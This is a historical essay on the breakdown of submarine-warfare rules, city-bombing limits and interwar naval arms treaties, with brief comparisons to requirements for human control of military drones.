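The United States had entered the First World War largely over attacks on merchant shipping, and it had signed both the 1930 treaty and the 1936 protocol. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japanese aircraft began bombing Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare." The order, sent the day before Congress declared war, allowed American submarines and aircraft to attack Japanese merchant ships without warning. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* points out that this reversed a principle of American foreign policy, the freedom of the seas, that went back to the country's founding.

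The navy could act so quickly because its officers had already discussed the change. Joel Holwitt, a US Navy submarine officer, documents their planning in *Execute Against Japan* (2009). The navy had been drafting War Plan Orange, its plan for fighting Japan, since 1906. Over successive drafts the planners came to expect a naval war of attrition, according to a review of the book in *Japan Review*. Japan imported most of its oil and much of its food and raw materials, so sinking merchant ships was an obvious way to wear the country down. American submarines were also suited to the task because the navy had built them with enough range to accompany its battle fleet across the Pacific.

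Before the war, the Naval War College and experienced submarine officers argued for unrestricted submarine warfare, according to a summary of Holwitt's book in Navy Reads (2016). In late November 1941, Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that Hart would be authorized to wage it in part of the Far East if war with Japan began. StrategyPage's *Book Review* concludes that Holwitt disproves the common view that the navy adopted the policy only because of Pearl Harbor.

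Navies prepare many plans they never use, so the drafts alone do not prove that the United States would have broken the rule whatever happened. The message to Hart is stronger evidence, because it dealt with an expected war and preceded the Japanese attack. Pearl Harbor may have mattered more politically, since few Americans were likely to object on behalf of Japanese merchant crews after such an attack.

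The campaign began poorly. Holwitt describes American torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode on impact, and the navy did not fix all the faults until late 1943. After the war, a joint committee of the American army and navy credited US submarines with sinking about 4.8 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping, more than half of the total Japan lost. German submarines sank far more in the Second World War, about 14 million tons of Allied and neutral shipping, but the Allies could build replacements faster than Japan could.

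### Nimitz's answers and the Dönitz judgment

At Nuremberg the Allies charged Dönitz with breaking the 1936 protocol. Dönitz's lawyer, Kranzbühler, asked the court to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. The judges would not have accepted the argument that Dönitz was innocent because the Americans had done the same thing. Kranzbühler therefore said he wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules "in exactly the same way as the German Admiralty", not that it had committed a crime, according to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*. Harbin's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* recounts that the American judge Francis Biddle insisted on sending the questions. Kranzbühler put the answers in evidence on 2 July 1946.

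Nimitz stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. American submarines customarily attacked merchant ships without warning, except hospital ships and ships travelling under a safe conduct. He said the submarines generally did not rescue survivors if doing so meant "undue additional hazard to the submarine" or would prevent the submarine from carrying out its mission. He justified the order of 7 December by the Japanese attacks of that day. This justification resembles a claim of reprisal, but it is hard to reconcile with the message to Hart in November.

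The judges declined to convict Dönitz over German submarine attacks on British armed merchant ships, given how Britain had used those ships. But they held that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones had violated the protocol. The states that wrote the rules of 1930 and 1936 knew that both sides had declared such zones in the First World War, but made no exception for them.

The judges read the rules most strictly when they considered Dönitz's orders about survivors. In late 1939 he told commanders not to pick survivors up. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the liner Laconia, which was carrying 2,732 people, including 1,793 Italian prisoners of war, and the submarine's captain began a rescue, according to *How a US War Crime Against a German Rescue Mission Helped Exonerate a Nazi Admiral at Nuremberg* (2025). Dönitz approved and sent more submarines to help. An American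 aircraft then bombed the first submarine while it was towing lifeboats, and that same month Dönitz repeated his ban on rescues in what became known as the Laconia order.

The judges did not find it proven that Dönitz meant his commanders to kill survivors, but they called the orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure". His lawyers argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true but said that a commander who could not rescue the crew was not allowed to sink the ship and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope", according to PHDN's text of the judgment.

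Yet the judges gave Dönitz no punishment for breaking the submarine rules, and his ten-year sentence rested on his other crimes. They cited Nimitz's answers and a British order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The judges upheld the rule and did not excuse the American or British practice, but by imposing no penalty they left future commanders little reason to fear breaking it.

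A British military court took a looser approach to rescue two weeks later, in the trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle, an officer who had passed on the Laconia order. According to the report of *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), an order not to rescue survivors because doing so would endanger the submarine was legal, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. Nuremberg's strict reading would have kept submarines from attacking most merchant ships in dangerous waters, while the British report covered only a commander's duty to survivors after he had sunk their ship.

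### Bad fit or military necessity?

Harbin, an American naval lawyer, argues that the Nimitz evidence proved the submarine rule impractical, and that impractical rules undermine respect for law. German surface ships offer some support for this view. In 1939, while the German navy was abandoning the prize rules for submarines, its warship Admiral Graf Spee sank nine merchant ships without killing any of their crews. It had strong guns and a supply ship to take its prisoners. The comparison is imperfect, because the Graf Spee hunted lone ships far from British bases, and some German surface raiders later opened fire without warning too.

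The poor fit between submarines and the prize rules explains less about Germany's decision to abandon those rules in 1917. By Holtzendorff's own account, submarines were sinking 400,000 tons a month under the limited campaign, two-thirds of what he forecast for unrestricted warfare. They sank roughly twice as much at the peak in April 1917, so the limits had reduced sinkings, but they had not made the submarine useless. Holtzendorff also wanted to frighten neutral ships away, and the rules would have obstructed that plan even if German submarines could have stopped and searched ships in perfect safety.

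The claim that necessity would have broken any rule fits Germany in 1917 better than the United States in 1941. Holtzendorff thought the alternative to sinking on sight was exhaustion and the end of Germany's position as a world power. The American navy had prepared to drop the prize rules before it had lost a battle, because it expected that doing so would help it win. If military necessity includes a large expected advantage, almost any useful weapon could qualify, and the claim would be little help in predicting when a rule will break.

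Fear of powerful neutrals explains more of the timing. Germany backed down in 1915 and 1916 when the United States threatened to break off relations, and dropped its pledge once its leaders decided that American entry would come too late to matter. The United States faced little such pressure in December 1941, since most of the major powers were already at war. Howard Levie, a scholar of the law of war whom Harbin quotes, predicted in 1993 that belligerents in a third world war would again find reasons not to apply the protocol, but that in a smaller conflict pressure from neutrals might be enough to make them comply. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on each navy's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight.

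Some narrower limits survived. The German Naval War Command considered ordering attacks on shipwrecked crews as a reprisal, according to a document in Harvard Law School's transcript. It worried that the enemy would do the same to German crews, who usually had to rely on the enemy for rescue. Individual commanders on both sides still killed survivors, among them the German Heinz Eck, whom a British court sentenced to death, but neither navy made it a general policy. The American navy also enforced its exemption for ships with a safe conduct. In April 1945 the submarine Queenfish sank the Awa Maru, a Japanese ship that the United States had promised not to attack, and the navy court-martialled the submarine's captain. These limits hardly restricted the navies, which could still sink most enemy shipping.

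A requirement that a person approve each target could meet the same difficulty as the prize rules. If jamming cut off the operator, a strict rule would make the drone turn back or crash without striking, much as the prize rules could make a submarine let a merchant ship pass. Commanders might accept the loss if jamming were rare, but they would find it much harder if it stopped most of their drones.

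Rewriting a rule to suit a weapon can also leave the rule with little effect. Under the US Navy's current handbook, submarines must still search for survivors after an attack, unless this would cause undue danger or prevent them from completing their mission. Harbin lists the circumstances in which the handbook relaxes the 1936 protocol, including when the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and obeying the protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or defeat its mission. In a major war, that description could fit most of the enemy's merchant ships.

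## City bombing in the Second World War

The limits on bombing cities never became a treaty, unlike the submarine rules, which were binding law when navies broke them. When war began in 1939, the bombing limits consisted of unratified draft rules, a League of Nations resolution and promises the main belligerents exchanged within a few days. In form they were closer to today's declarations on military AI than to the submarine protocol. Britain kept its promise for more than eight months, but by 1945 British and American bombers were burning whole cities.

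### The draft rules and Roosevelt's appeal

The Hague conventions of 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended places. But no rule prohibited indiscriminate bombing of civilians in defended places, as the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* explains, and aircraft made this gap far more dangerous.

Jurists from six countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague between December 1922 and February 1923. Their draft, in the ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Airmen could attack only military objectives, such as troops, depots, important arms factories and transport lines in military use. Away from the front, if they could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they "must abstain from bombing". Near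 the fighting, they could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. The American delegation complained that the term "military objective", a British suggestion, left too much to the individual commander.

No government ratified the draft. In 1930 a British air minister told Parliament that the powers had been unable to agree on it (Hansard, 1930). In 1938 Britain persuaded the League Assembly, in which 49 states took part, to adopt some general principles as a basis for future limits, a minister later recalled (Hansard, 1939). The principles were that the intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, that targets had to be identifiable, and that airmen had to avoid hitting nearby civilians through negligence.

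On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt (1939) cabled the governments of Britain, France, Italy, Germany and Poland. He asked each to declare that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air, on the understanding that all its opponents would do the same. That condition conflicts with "under no circumstances", because it would release a government from its pledge if an enemy bombed cities first.

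Britain accepted the same day. The British Embassy (1939) in Washington wrote that Britain's settled policy was already to bomb only "strictly military objectives", on the condition Roosevelt had suggested. In a reply forwarded by the American ambassador, Bullitt (1939), France said it had given similar orders but reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy broke the rules. Italy told Ambassador Phillips (1939) that the question did not arise, because Italy would not start military operations. The British ambassador in Washington, Lothian (1939), wrote that Britain understood Poland had agreed to give its commanders matching instructions.

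Adolf Hitler claimed to endorse the appeal "unconditionally", but he called the enemy's compliance a "self-evident prerequisite" for keeping his own order in force. According to Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939), the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, read the reply to the House of Lords, along with a German promise on poison gas that carried much the same condition. Germany mostly kept the promise on gas.

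None of these governments defined a breach or named anyone to judge whether one had occurred. Britain defined its bombing instructions in a paper that Lothian sent to Washington on 12 September, but he asked the Americans not to publicise it. People in Britain knew the government had promised that the air force would attack only military objectives, but not what it counted as one. Ministers could widen the definition without openly withdrawing the promise.

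### From Warsaw to London

A British minister later told the Commons that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the war (Hansard, 1943). Anthony Biddle, the American ambassador to Poland, reported that it was hard to explain many of the raids as anything but a deliberate attempt to terrorise civilians. The American minister in Romania relayed his telegram to Washington (Gunther, 1939).

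In mid-September Hitler's headquarters announced that Polish towns which resisted would lose the "excessive consideration" that German forces had shown them, and blamed the Polish government for whatever followed. Kirk (1939), the American chargé in Berlin, sent the announcement home. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took it as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt. On 18 September Roosevelt, in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, said he was "deeply shocked" and asked the belligerents to renew their orders. A week later German aircraft carried out their heaviest raid on Warsaw, which soon surrendered. Bombs and shells killed perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 civilians during the siege. Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city at the front. That would have permitted some of the bombing even under the 1923 draft, but not attacks meant to spread terror.

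Britain could have claimed that this released it from its promise, which depended on compliance by its "opponents", including Germany, but it did not do so for months. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, attributes British restraint partly to moral scruples and fear of a massive German air attack on British cities. In Sallagar's account, Hitler had no such scruples but held back because he lacked bases close to Britain, hoped that it would make peace after France fell, and wanted to save terror bombing for an enemy who was already beaten.

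On 14 May 1940 German bombers attacked Rotterdam while German and Dutch officers were negotiating its surrender. German commanders tried to call off the raid, but more than half the crews did not get the signal in time. Their bombs set fire to the city centre and killed about 850 people. Wartime Allied accounts put the death toll at 30,000. The next day the British War Cabinet allowed bombers to attack targets east of the Rhine, and that night about a hundred of them set out for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

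Until then British bombers had kept to "purely military objectives" in the narrowest sense. Now they could attack targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments. Sallagar calls this the last identifiable firebreak between limited and unlimited bombing. He thinks ministers were responding both to Rotterdam, as they interpreted it, and to the crisis at the front, and that they wrongly believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose. The crisis probably mattered more, because ministers had been discussing an attack on the Ruhr for months and German tanks had just broken through in France.

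On the night of 24 August German crews bombed London, probably by mistake, while looking for targets along the Thames. Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, sent about eighty bombers to Berlin the following night. They did little damage, but more raids followed, and on 4 September Hitler publicly threatened to wipe out British cities. Three days later his air force began massive attacks on London. *The Impact of Total War*, an encyclopedia article, describes the first targets as military, such as the docks, though the bombs also killed many people in residential areas. The later night raids were too inaccurate to be a real attempt to hit military targets. By May 1941 German bombing had killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain.

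Sallagar argues that Hitler would have attacked London even without this apparent chain of retaliation, which began with a navigation error. Hitler doubted that his planned invasion would succeed and needed a way out of it, on this account, and the Berlin raids gave him an excuse. Such motives are hard to prove, but the scale of the assault fits this explanation better than it fits revenge for a few minor raids.

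### From the Butt Report to Hamburg

Britain had already given up most daylight bombing of Germany. After German fighters destroyed 12 of 22 Wellington bombers on a raid near Heligoland in December 1939, Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's bomber arm, increasingly flew at night. In the dark, crews had to estimate their position from speed, heading and time, with occasional glimpses of stars or the ground. They often reported hitting targets they had not come near.

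In 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, asked a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt to check those reports. Some bombers carried cameras that took a picture as the bombs fell. Butt worked out where 633 photographs from June and July had been taken and compared the locations with the crews' claims. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than 75 square miles. Of the crews who claimed to have attacked the target, one in three had come that close. The share was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, according to Fandom's *Butt Report*. About a third of the crews sent out did not claim to have reached the target, so only about one in five of all the aircraft dispatched came within five miles of it.

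The 1923 draft would have required Britain to abandon attacks that crews could not carry out with any accuracy, but Britain instead chose targets large enough to hit despite the errors. A speaker in *Area bombing*, a transcript on the website WW2History, explains that cities were the only targets average crews could reliably find. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular of the industrial workers". The directive authorised the command to use its forces "without restriction", as quoted in World War Two Daily's *Saturday 14 February 1942* (2019). The next day Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, clarified that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. According to *Area bombing*, the British government would have considered such an order illegal before the war.

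The War Cabinet had already approved a raid on the centre of Mannheim in December 1940, after German bombers devastated Coventry. A directive of July 1941, a month before Butt finished his report, named civilian morale as a main target alongside railways. Sallagar therefore concludes that the 1942 decision ratified existing practice. Butt's figures made the policy easier to defend, but they cannot have prompted it.

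Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command eight days after the directive, pursued the policy with more conviction than his predecessors. At first the results hardly improved. In eight raids on German cities that April, photographs rarely showed the target, according to the Canadian official history. During a raid on Berlin in August 1943, only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point, according to a later chapter. That raid was a failure by the standard of 1939, yet it did considerable damage to the city, destroying 13 industrial works and 2,115 houses.

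In January 1943 the British and Americans agreed on a joint bombing directive at Casablanca. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* quotes the directive's aim of wrecking Germany's military and economic systems and undermining morale until the capacity for armed resistance was "fatally weakened". It adds that German morale did not collapse.

The stated intention in Harris's order for the attack on Hamburg was simply to destroy the city. British bombers struck on four nights from 24 July 1943, while American aircraft attacked shipyards and an engine factory by day. During the second British raid, in hot, dry weather, the fires merged into a firestorm that drew in air at hurricane force and suffocated people in their shelters. Most estimates of the death toll from all the raids are between about 34,000 and 43,000.

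### The American path to Tokyo

American air commanders entered the war believing that bombers flying by day in tight, heavily armed formations could protect themselves and hit individual factories. German fighters soon showed that the formations could not protect themselves. The Americans lost sixty bombers in each of two raids, in August and October 1943, whose targets included the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt. Britain had responded to such losses by bombing at night, but the Americans instead paused their deepest raids and then introduced fighters with enough range to escort the bombers.

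Cloud was harder to overcome. Crews often had to bomb by radar, which could usually find a city but not a particular factory. In *The Paradox of Precision*, a student thesis, Nicholas Chrimicles disputes the standard account that the Americans gave up precision bombing, and argues that their commitment to it lasted throughout the war. Frederick Anderson, a senior American air general, insisted in April 1945 that his forces had never had a policy of area attacks on German cities, though he conceded that radar bombing often had that result. Both have a case about stated policy in Europe, but that policy made less difference to people living around a railway yard.

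The Americans did change policy in Japan. From November 1944, B-29 bombers based in the Mariana Islands attacked aircraft factories by day from about 30,000 feet. Winds of well over 100 miles an hour carried the bombs off course, and cloud hid the targets. On the first raid against Tokyo, only 24 of 111 aircraft bombed their target factory. The long climb strained the engines and used fuel, and mechanical failures added to the losses. The air force had spent some three billion dollars on the B-29, and Henry Arnold, the air force's commander, wanted results. In January 1945 he replaced the local commander, Haywood Hansell, who favoured precision attacks, with Curtis LeMay.

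LeMay first tried Hansell's methods and did little better. He then sent the bombers in at night, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet, with most of their guns removed to make room for incendiaries. Flying low avoided the worst winds and saved fuel, and he gambled that Japan's night defences were weak. On 9–10 March, 279 aircraft dropped about 1,665 tons of bombs on a part of Tokyo with some 100,000 people per square mile. The fires burned about 16 square miles and left a million people homeless. A Japanese police count put the dead at nearly 84,000. Many historians estimate about 100,000, and some think the total was higher because whole families died and records burned. The Americans lost 14 aircraft. By August they had attacked more than sixty Japanese cities in this way.

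As with submarines, preparations began before the battlefield problem arose. In November 1941, while the United States and Japan were still at peace, the US Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told reporters in confidence that in a war American bombers would set fire to Japan's "paper cities". In 1943 the army built and burned replicas of Japanese houses in the Utah desert. LeMay's difficulties with wind and cloud explain the date of the Tokyo raid, but planners had been developing firebombing for years.

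### Why the limits gave way

The best-supported explanation for the shift to bombing cities is that bombers could not hit permitted targets, as Butt's photographs and the failed raids from the Marianas showed, but this does not explain everything. By the spring of 1944 Bomber Command was hitting French railway yards with an accuracy impossible in 1941. Yet in the last three months of that year it still dropped more than half its bombs on cities, partly because Harris believed in the policy and resisted orders to concentrate on oil. Better aim did not bring back the old limit once an air force had organised itself around burning cities.

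Britain also had few other ways to strike at Germany after France fell. In September 1940 Churchill told his colleagues that "the Bombers alone provide the means of victory". Without the night offensive, Britain would have done almost nothing to Germany directly while German bombers attacked London, and later while Soviet armies did most of the fighting. That pressure helps explain the bombing from 1940 to 1942. It was much weaker by February 1945, when Allied armies stood on Germany's borders and Allied bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden.

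Accidents gave governments reasons or excuses to act. The bombing of Rotterdam was only partly an accident, because the Germans had threatened to destroy the city before their recall signal failed. The bombs that fell on London in August 1940 were probably a mistake, but British leaders could not have known this. A lawful reprisal would have required each government to find out what the other had intended before it answered, and neither waited to do so. Reprisal explains a few raids well, such as those on Berlin and Mannheim, but it is a poor explanation for campaigns that lasted years.

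Sallagar puts the most weight on gradual habituation. He argues that anger at German conduct wore down British scruples, and that each step was so small that none seemed to need a deliberate decision. By 1942 the only real alternative to attacking cities was to stop bombing altogether. The order of events in Britain supports him, though he admits that studying one war in which restraint failed biases his conclusions. His explanation fits the American bombing of Japan less well, because the Americans had planned to burn Japanese cities before any habituation could occur.

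Britain, as he describes it, is the more worrying precedent for human control. Ministers never announced that they were giving up the promise of 1939. They kept the phrase "military objective" but widened it to include first oil plants and railways, and eventually workers' homes. A government could reinterpret "appropriate levels of human judgment" just as quietly, but an explicit requirement that an operator approve every target would be harder to stretch.

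### Dissent and official descriptions

Governments announced the steps they could blame on the enemy. Germany publicised its threat to Polish towns and presented the attack on London as revenge. On 10 May 1940 Britain declared that it reserved the right to respond as it thought fit if Germany bombed civilians. The Air Ministry also advertised the size of its raids. Its booklet *Bomber Command Continues* had a chapter on the May 1942 attack on Cologne titled "The Hammer Falls: One Thousand Bombers Over Cologne".

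The government was not open about the aim of the raids. An earlier booklet, the Air Ministry's *Bomber Command* (1941), had described the campaign as "The Attack on Nazi Industry", and ministers kept describing it that way after the secret directive of 1942. When the Labour MP Richard Stokes asked in 1943 whether Britain had turned to bombing whole towns, the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, told him that policy had not changed. Harris found this dishonest. That October he urged the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was "the destruction of German cities, the killing of German workers", but the ministry refused. Sinclair privately explained that frank answers might lead church leaders to condemn the bombing, which could damage the crews' morale.

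George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, condemned it anyway. In the House of Lords on 9 February 1944, he accepted that attacks on factories and railways were legitimate even if civilians died. But he argued that obliterating a whole town because it contained some military targets was out of all proportion, and he asked the government to justify its policy. Viscount Cranborne replied for the government that the raids were directed at Germany's war effort and were not terror attacks. The bombing continued unchanged. Many people later believed that Bell was not made Archbishop of Canterbury because of the speech, though nobody has proved it.

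The writer Vera Brittain's essay against the bombing appeared in the United States in March 1944, supported by 28 clergymen and other public figures. Roosevelt, who had called such bombing "inhuman barbarism" in 1939, had his secretary publish a reply defending it as a way to shorten the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had more power than Bell or Brittain and achieved slightly more. In June 1945 he told President Harry Truman that he did not want the United States to gain a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. He kept Kyoto off the atomic bomb target list, but the fire raids continued.

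American officials described the burning of Tokyo as an attack on the small workshops that supplied Japan's war industry. The workshops existed, but LeMay's crews were aiming at whole districts. In Britain, Churchill came closest to abandoning the official description of the bombing. On 28 March 1945, after Dresden, he wrote to his military chiefs that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected, and Churchill replaced the note with a milder one that did not mention terror.

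## The naval arms treaties between the wars

Between the wars the main naval powers agreed to limit how many large warships each could own, how big the ships could be and what guns they could carry. The submarine rules and the bombing promises instead governed how armed forces used their weapons. Japan and Germany left the naval agreements before the Second World War began, Japan by giving the required notice and Germany by a denunciation that Britain disputed.

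### Tonnage and guns

In 1921 the three strongest navies were planning fleets that would have strained their governments' budgets. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had also approved a large programme, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, was willing to accept limits because they would force the Americans to shrink their fleet too, making it less of a threat in the Pacific.

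The Washington Treaty of February 1922 fixed a total tonnage for each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists the totals, which were in a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed to start none for ten years. Tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without its fuel.

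The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their total, and navies were soon competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. *Warships After London* says that France and Japan used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battleship fleets.

The London treaty of 1930 extended limits on total tonnage to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not join that part. The treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches, usually called heavy cruisers, and those with smaller guns. It also put off building most new battleships until the end of 1936 and contained the submarine rules.

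| Power | Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 ships, 180,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 ships, 146,800 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit on the total |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit on the total |

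The second London treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, dropped the limits on total tonnage. As printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships, lowered the maximum calibre of their guns to 14 inches and banned building heavy cruisers until 1943. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before work began.

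### How the limits ended

The Washington Treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty at the earliest date. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and had acted alone under Article 23 because the other powers had refused to give notice jointly. He also said that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy. Two months earlier, however, the Japanese naval staff had asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns.

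In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934), the American secretary of state regretted the notice but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would stay in force for two more years, which left time to negotiate.

The negotiations failed over Japan's demand for a "common upper limit", a single maximum for every navy. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued that equal fleets would not make the powers equally secure, because they had different distances to cover and different coasts and possessions to defend. A country already protected by geography would gain a large advantage from an equal fleet. Japan's complaint was also reasonable on its own terms, since the ratios kept its navy permanently smaller than two others. Its delegation withdrew from the London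 conference on 15 January 1936, and the remaining powers made their treaty without it.

Because Japan had left, the treaty needed a way to respond to ships built outside it. Its escalator clauses let the parties exceed particular limits, after giving notice and consulting one another, if an outsider built beyond them. Under a separate condition, the gun limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches unless every power that had signed the Washington Treaty accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

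Japan refused on 27 March 1937 to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). It had already told the British that it opposed limits on the type of ship without limits on the number, according to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* records that in June the Americans asked the other powers to keep to the limit regardless. Japan refused again, and the United States chose 16-inch guns for its next battleships. Britain had begun two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington limits expired, and had to order their guns before Japan answered, so the ships went to war with 14-inch guns.

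The limit on battleship size was raised next. In early 1938 Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons, as Time reported, and asked whether this was true, but Japan declined to say. On 30 June, after three months of talks, the three governments raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain signed a matching protocol with Germany the same day. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the powers could agree on (Hansard, 1938). For the time being, Britain planned to build no battleship above 40,000 tons.

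Germany's limits came from a separate agreement with Britain. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small navy with no submarines, but Hitler openly broke with the treaty's military terms in March 1935. That June, Britain accepted a German fleet up to 35 per cent the size of its own, which it called a "permanent relationship" in its note to Germany (NavWeaps, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*). Germany could build up to 45 per cent of Britain's submarine strength, and reserved the right to reach parity if it thought the situation required it. In December 1938 it announced that it would do so.

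Hitler denounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in a speech on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain promised to defend Poland. Germany argued that Britain was encircling it and had therefore "unilaterally deprived" the agreement of its basis (World War II Database, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied in June that the agreement was expressly permanent. Officials in London had already pointed out that it contained no clause for denunciation, according to Papers Past's *German Navy*. Britain had the better legal case, but this did not limit what German shipyards could build. In January, Hitler had already approved a fleet far larger than the agreement allowed.

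### The Mogami class

By 1930 Japan had already built or begun all twelve heavy cruisers that the London treaty allowed it. Its navy wanted more, so it designed the four ships of the Mogami class, which counted as light cruisers but could become heavy cruisers later. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest the light category allowed, in five triple turrets. The navy designed the mountings so that a shipyard could replace each triple turret with a twin 8-inch one.

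Japan began building the Mogami in October 1931, launched it in March 1934 and completed it in July 1935, while the treaty was still in force. The design therefore dates from more than three years before Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The ships proved too lightly built for their armament, and the navy had to strengthen them after gunnery trials and a typhoon in September 1935 damaged their hulls.

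The 1930 limits on cruisers expired at the end of 1936, but the Japanese navy did not fit larger guns to its Mogami-class cruisers until 1939 and early 1940. It first needed to make twenty new turrets, and the last two ships still had the smaller guns when they joined the fleet in October 1937. Once the turrets were ready, each conversion took several months, and the yards finished the whole class in about a year. Building the Mogami had taken nearly four years.

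The conversion broke no treaty. Japan was no longer bound by any limit on its cruisers, and it did not have to notify anyone, since it had stopped exchanging building information with Britain when the treaties lapsed (Hansard, 1937). The 1930 treaty had not forbidden navies to build cruisers whose guns they could easily replace. The Washington Treaty barred most changes to the main guns of the battleships that navies kept, and it barred governments from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for guns above 6 inches, but it had no similar rule for cruisers. The 1936 treaty did require four months' notice before a refit that moved a ship into another category, but Japan never joined it.

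Japan also built submarine tenders that it could turn into aircraft carriers, which took about a year for each ship. The United States similarly designed its North Carolina class of battleships for 14-inch guns but left room for 16-inch turrets in case the limit rose, which it did before work on the hulls had properly begun. Both navies kept to a limit while making it easy to abandon, but the American preparation was less troubling because the larger guns would become lawful under terms set in the treaty itself.

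Software can make such a change much faster, because an army whose drones can already pick their own targets may need no new hardware.

### Hidden tonnage

Several navies also exceeded the limits while they were in force, mostly by understating the weight of their ships. Italian and Japanese heavy cruisers were about a thousand tons or more over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan declared the Mogami at 8,500 tons, though it weighed more than 11,000. Italy's battleship Littorio and Germany's Bismarck were both officially 35,000 tons but actually displaced more than 40,000. The United States stretched the rules more openly. It listed two large carriers at 33,000 tons each and left out about 3,000 more, citing a clause that let navies add protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships.

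Some of the overruns may have begun as poor estimates, because a designer cannot know a ship's exact weight until it floats. But the larger ones were deliberate or at least known, and the governments did not report them. The treaties had no inspectors, so each party had to rely on what the others declared and what its naval attachés could see or guess.

Even so, the overruns were modest compared with what navies built after the limits ended. Japan began the Yamato in November 1937, when the treaties no longer bound it. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, both far beyond the old limits. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, naval attachés in Tokyo expected battleships of up to 50,000 tons with guns of about 16 inches, so foreign observers knew large ships were coming but underestimated them.

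### Failure or delay?

Critics have often called the treaties ineffective, as the naval history site Naval Gazing (2019) notes. The treaties moved competition from battleships to cruisers, and some parties cheated. Japan and Germany left when they wanted larger fleets, so on this view the limits restrained only the powers that least needed restraint. The Washington Treaty also stopped the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which Japan attacked in December 1941.

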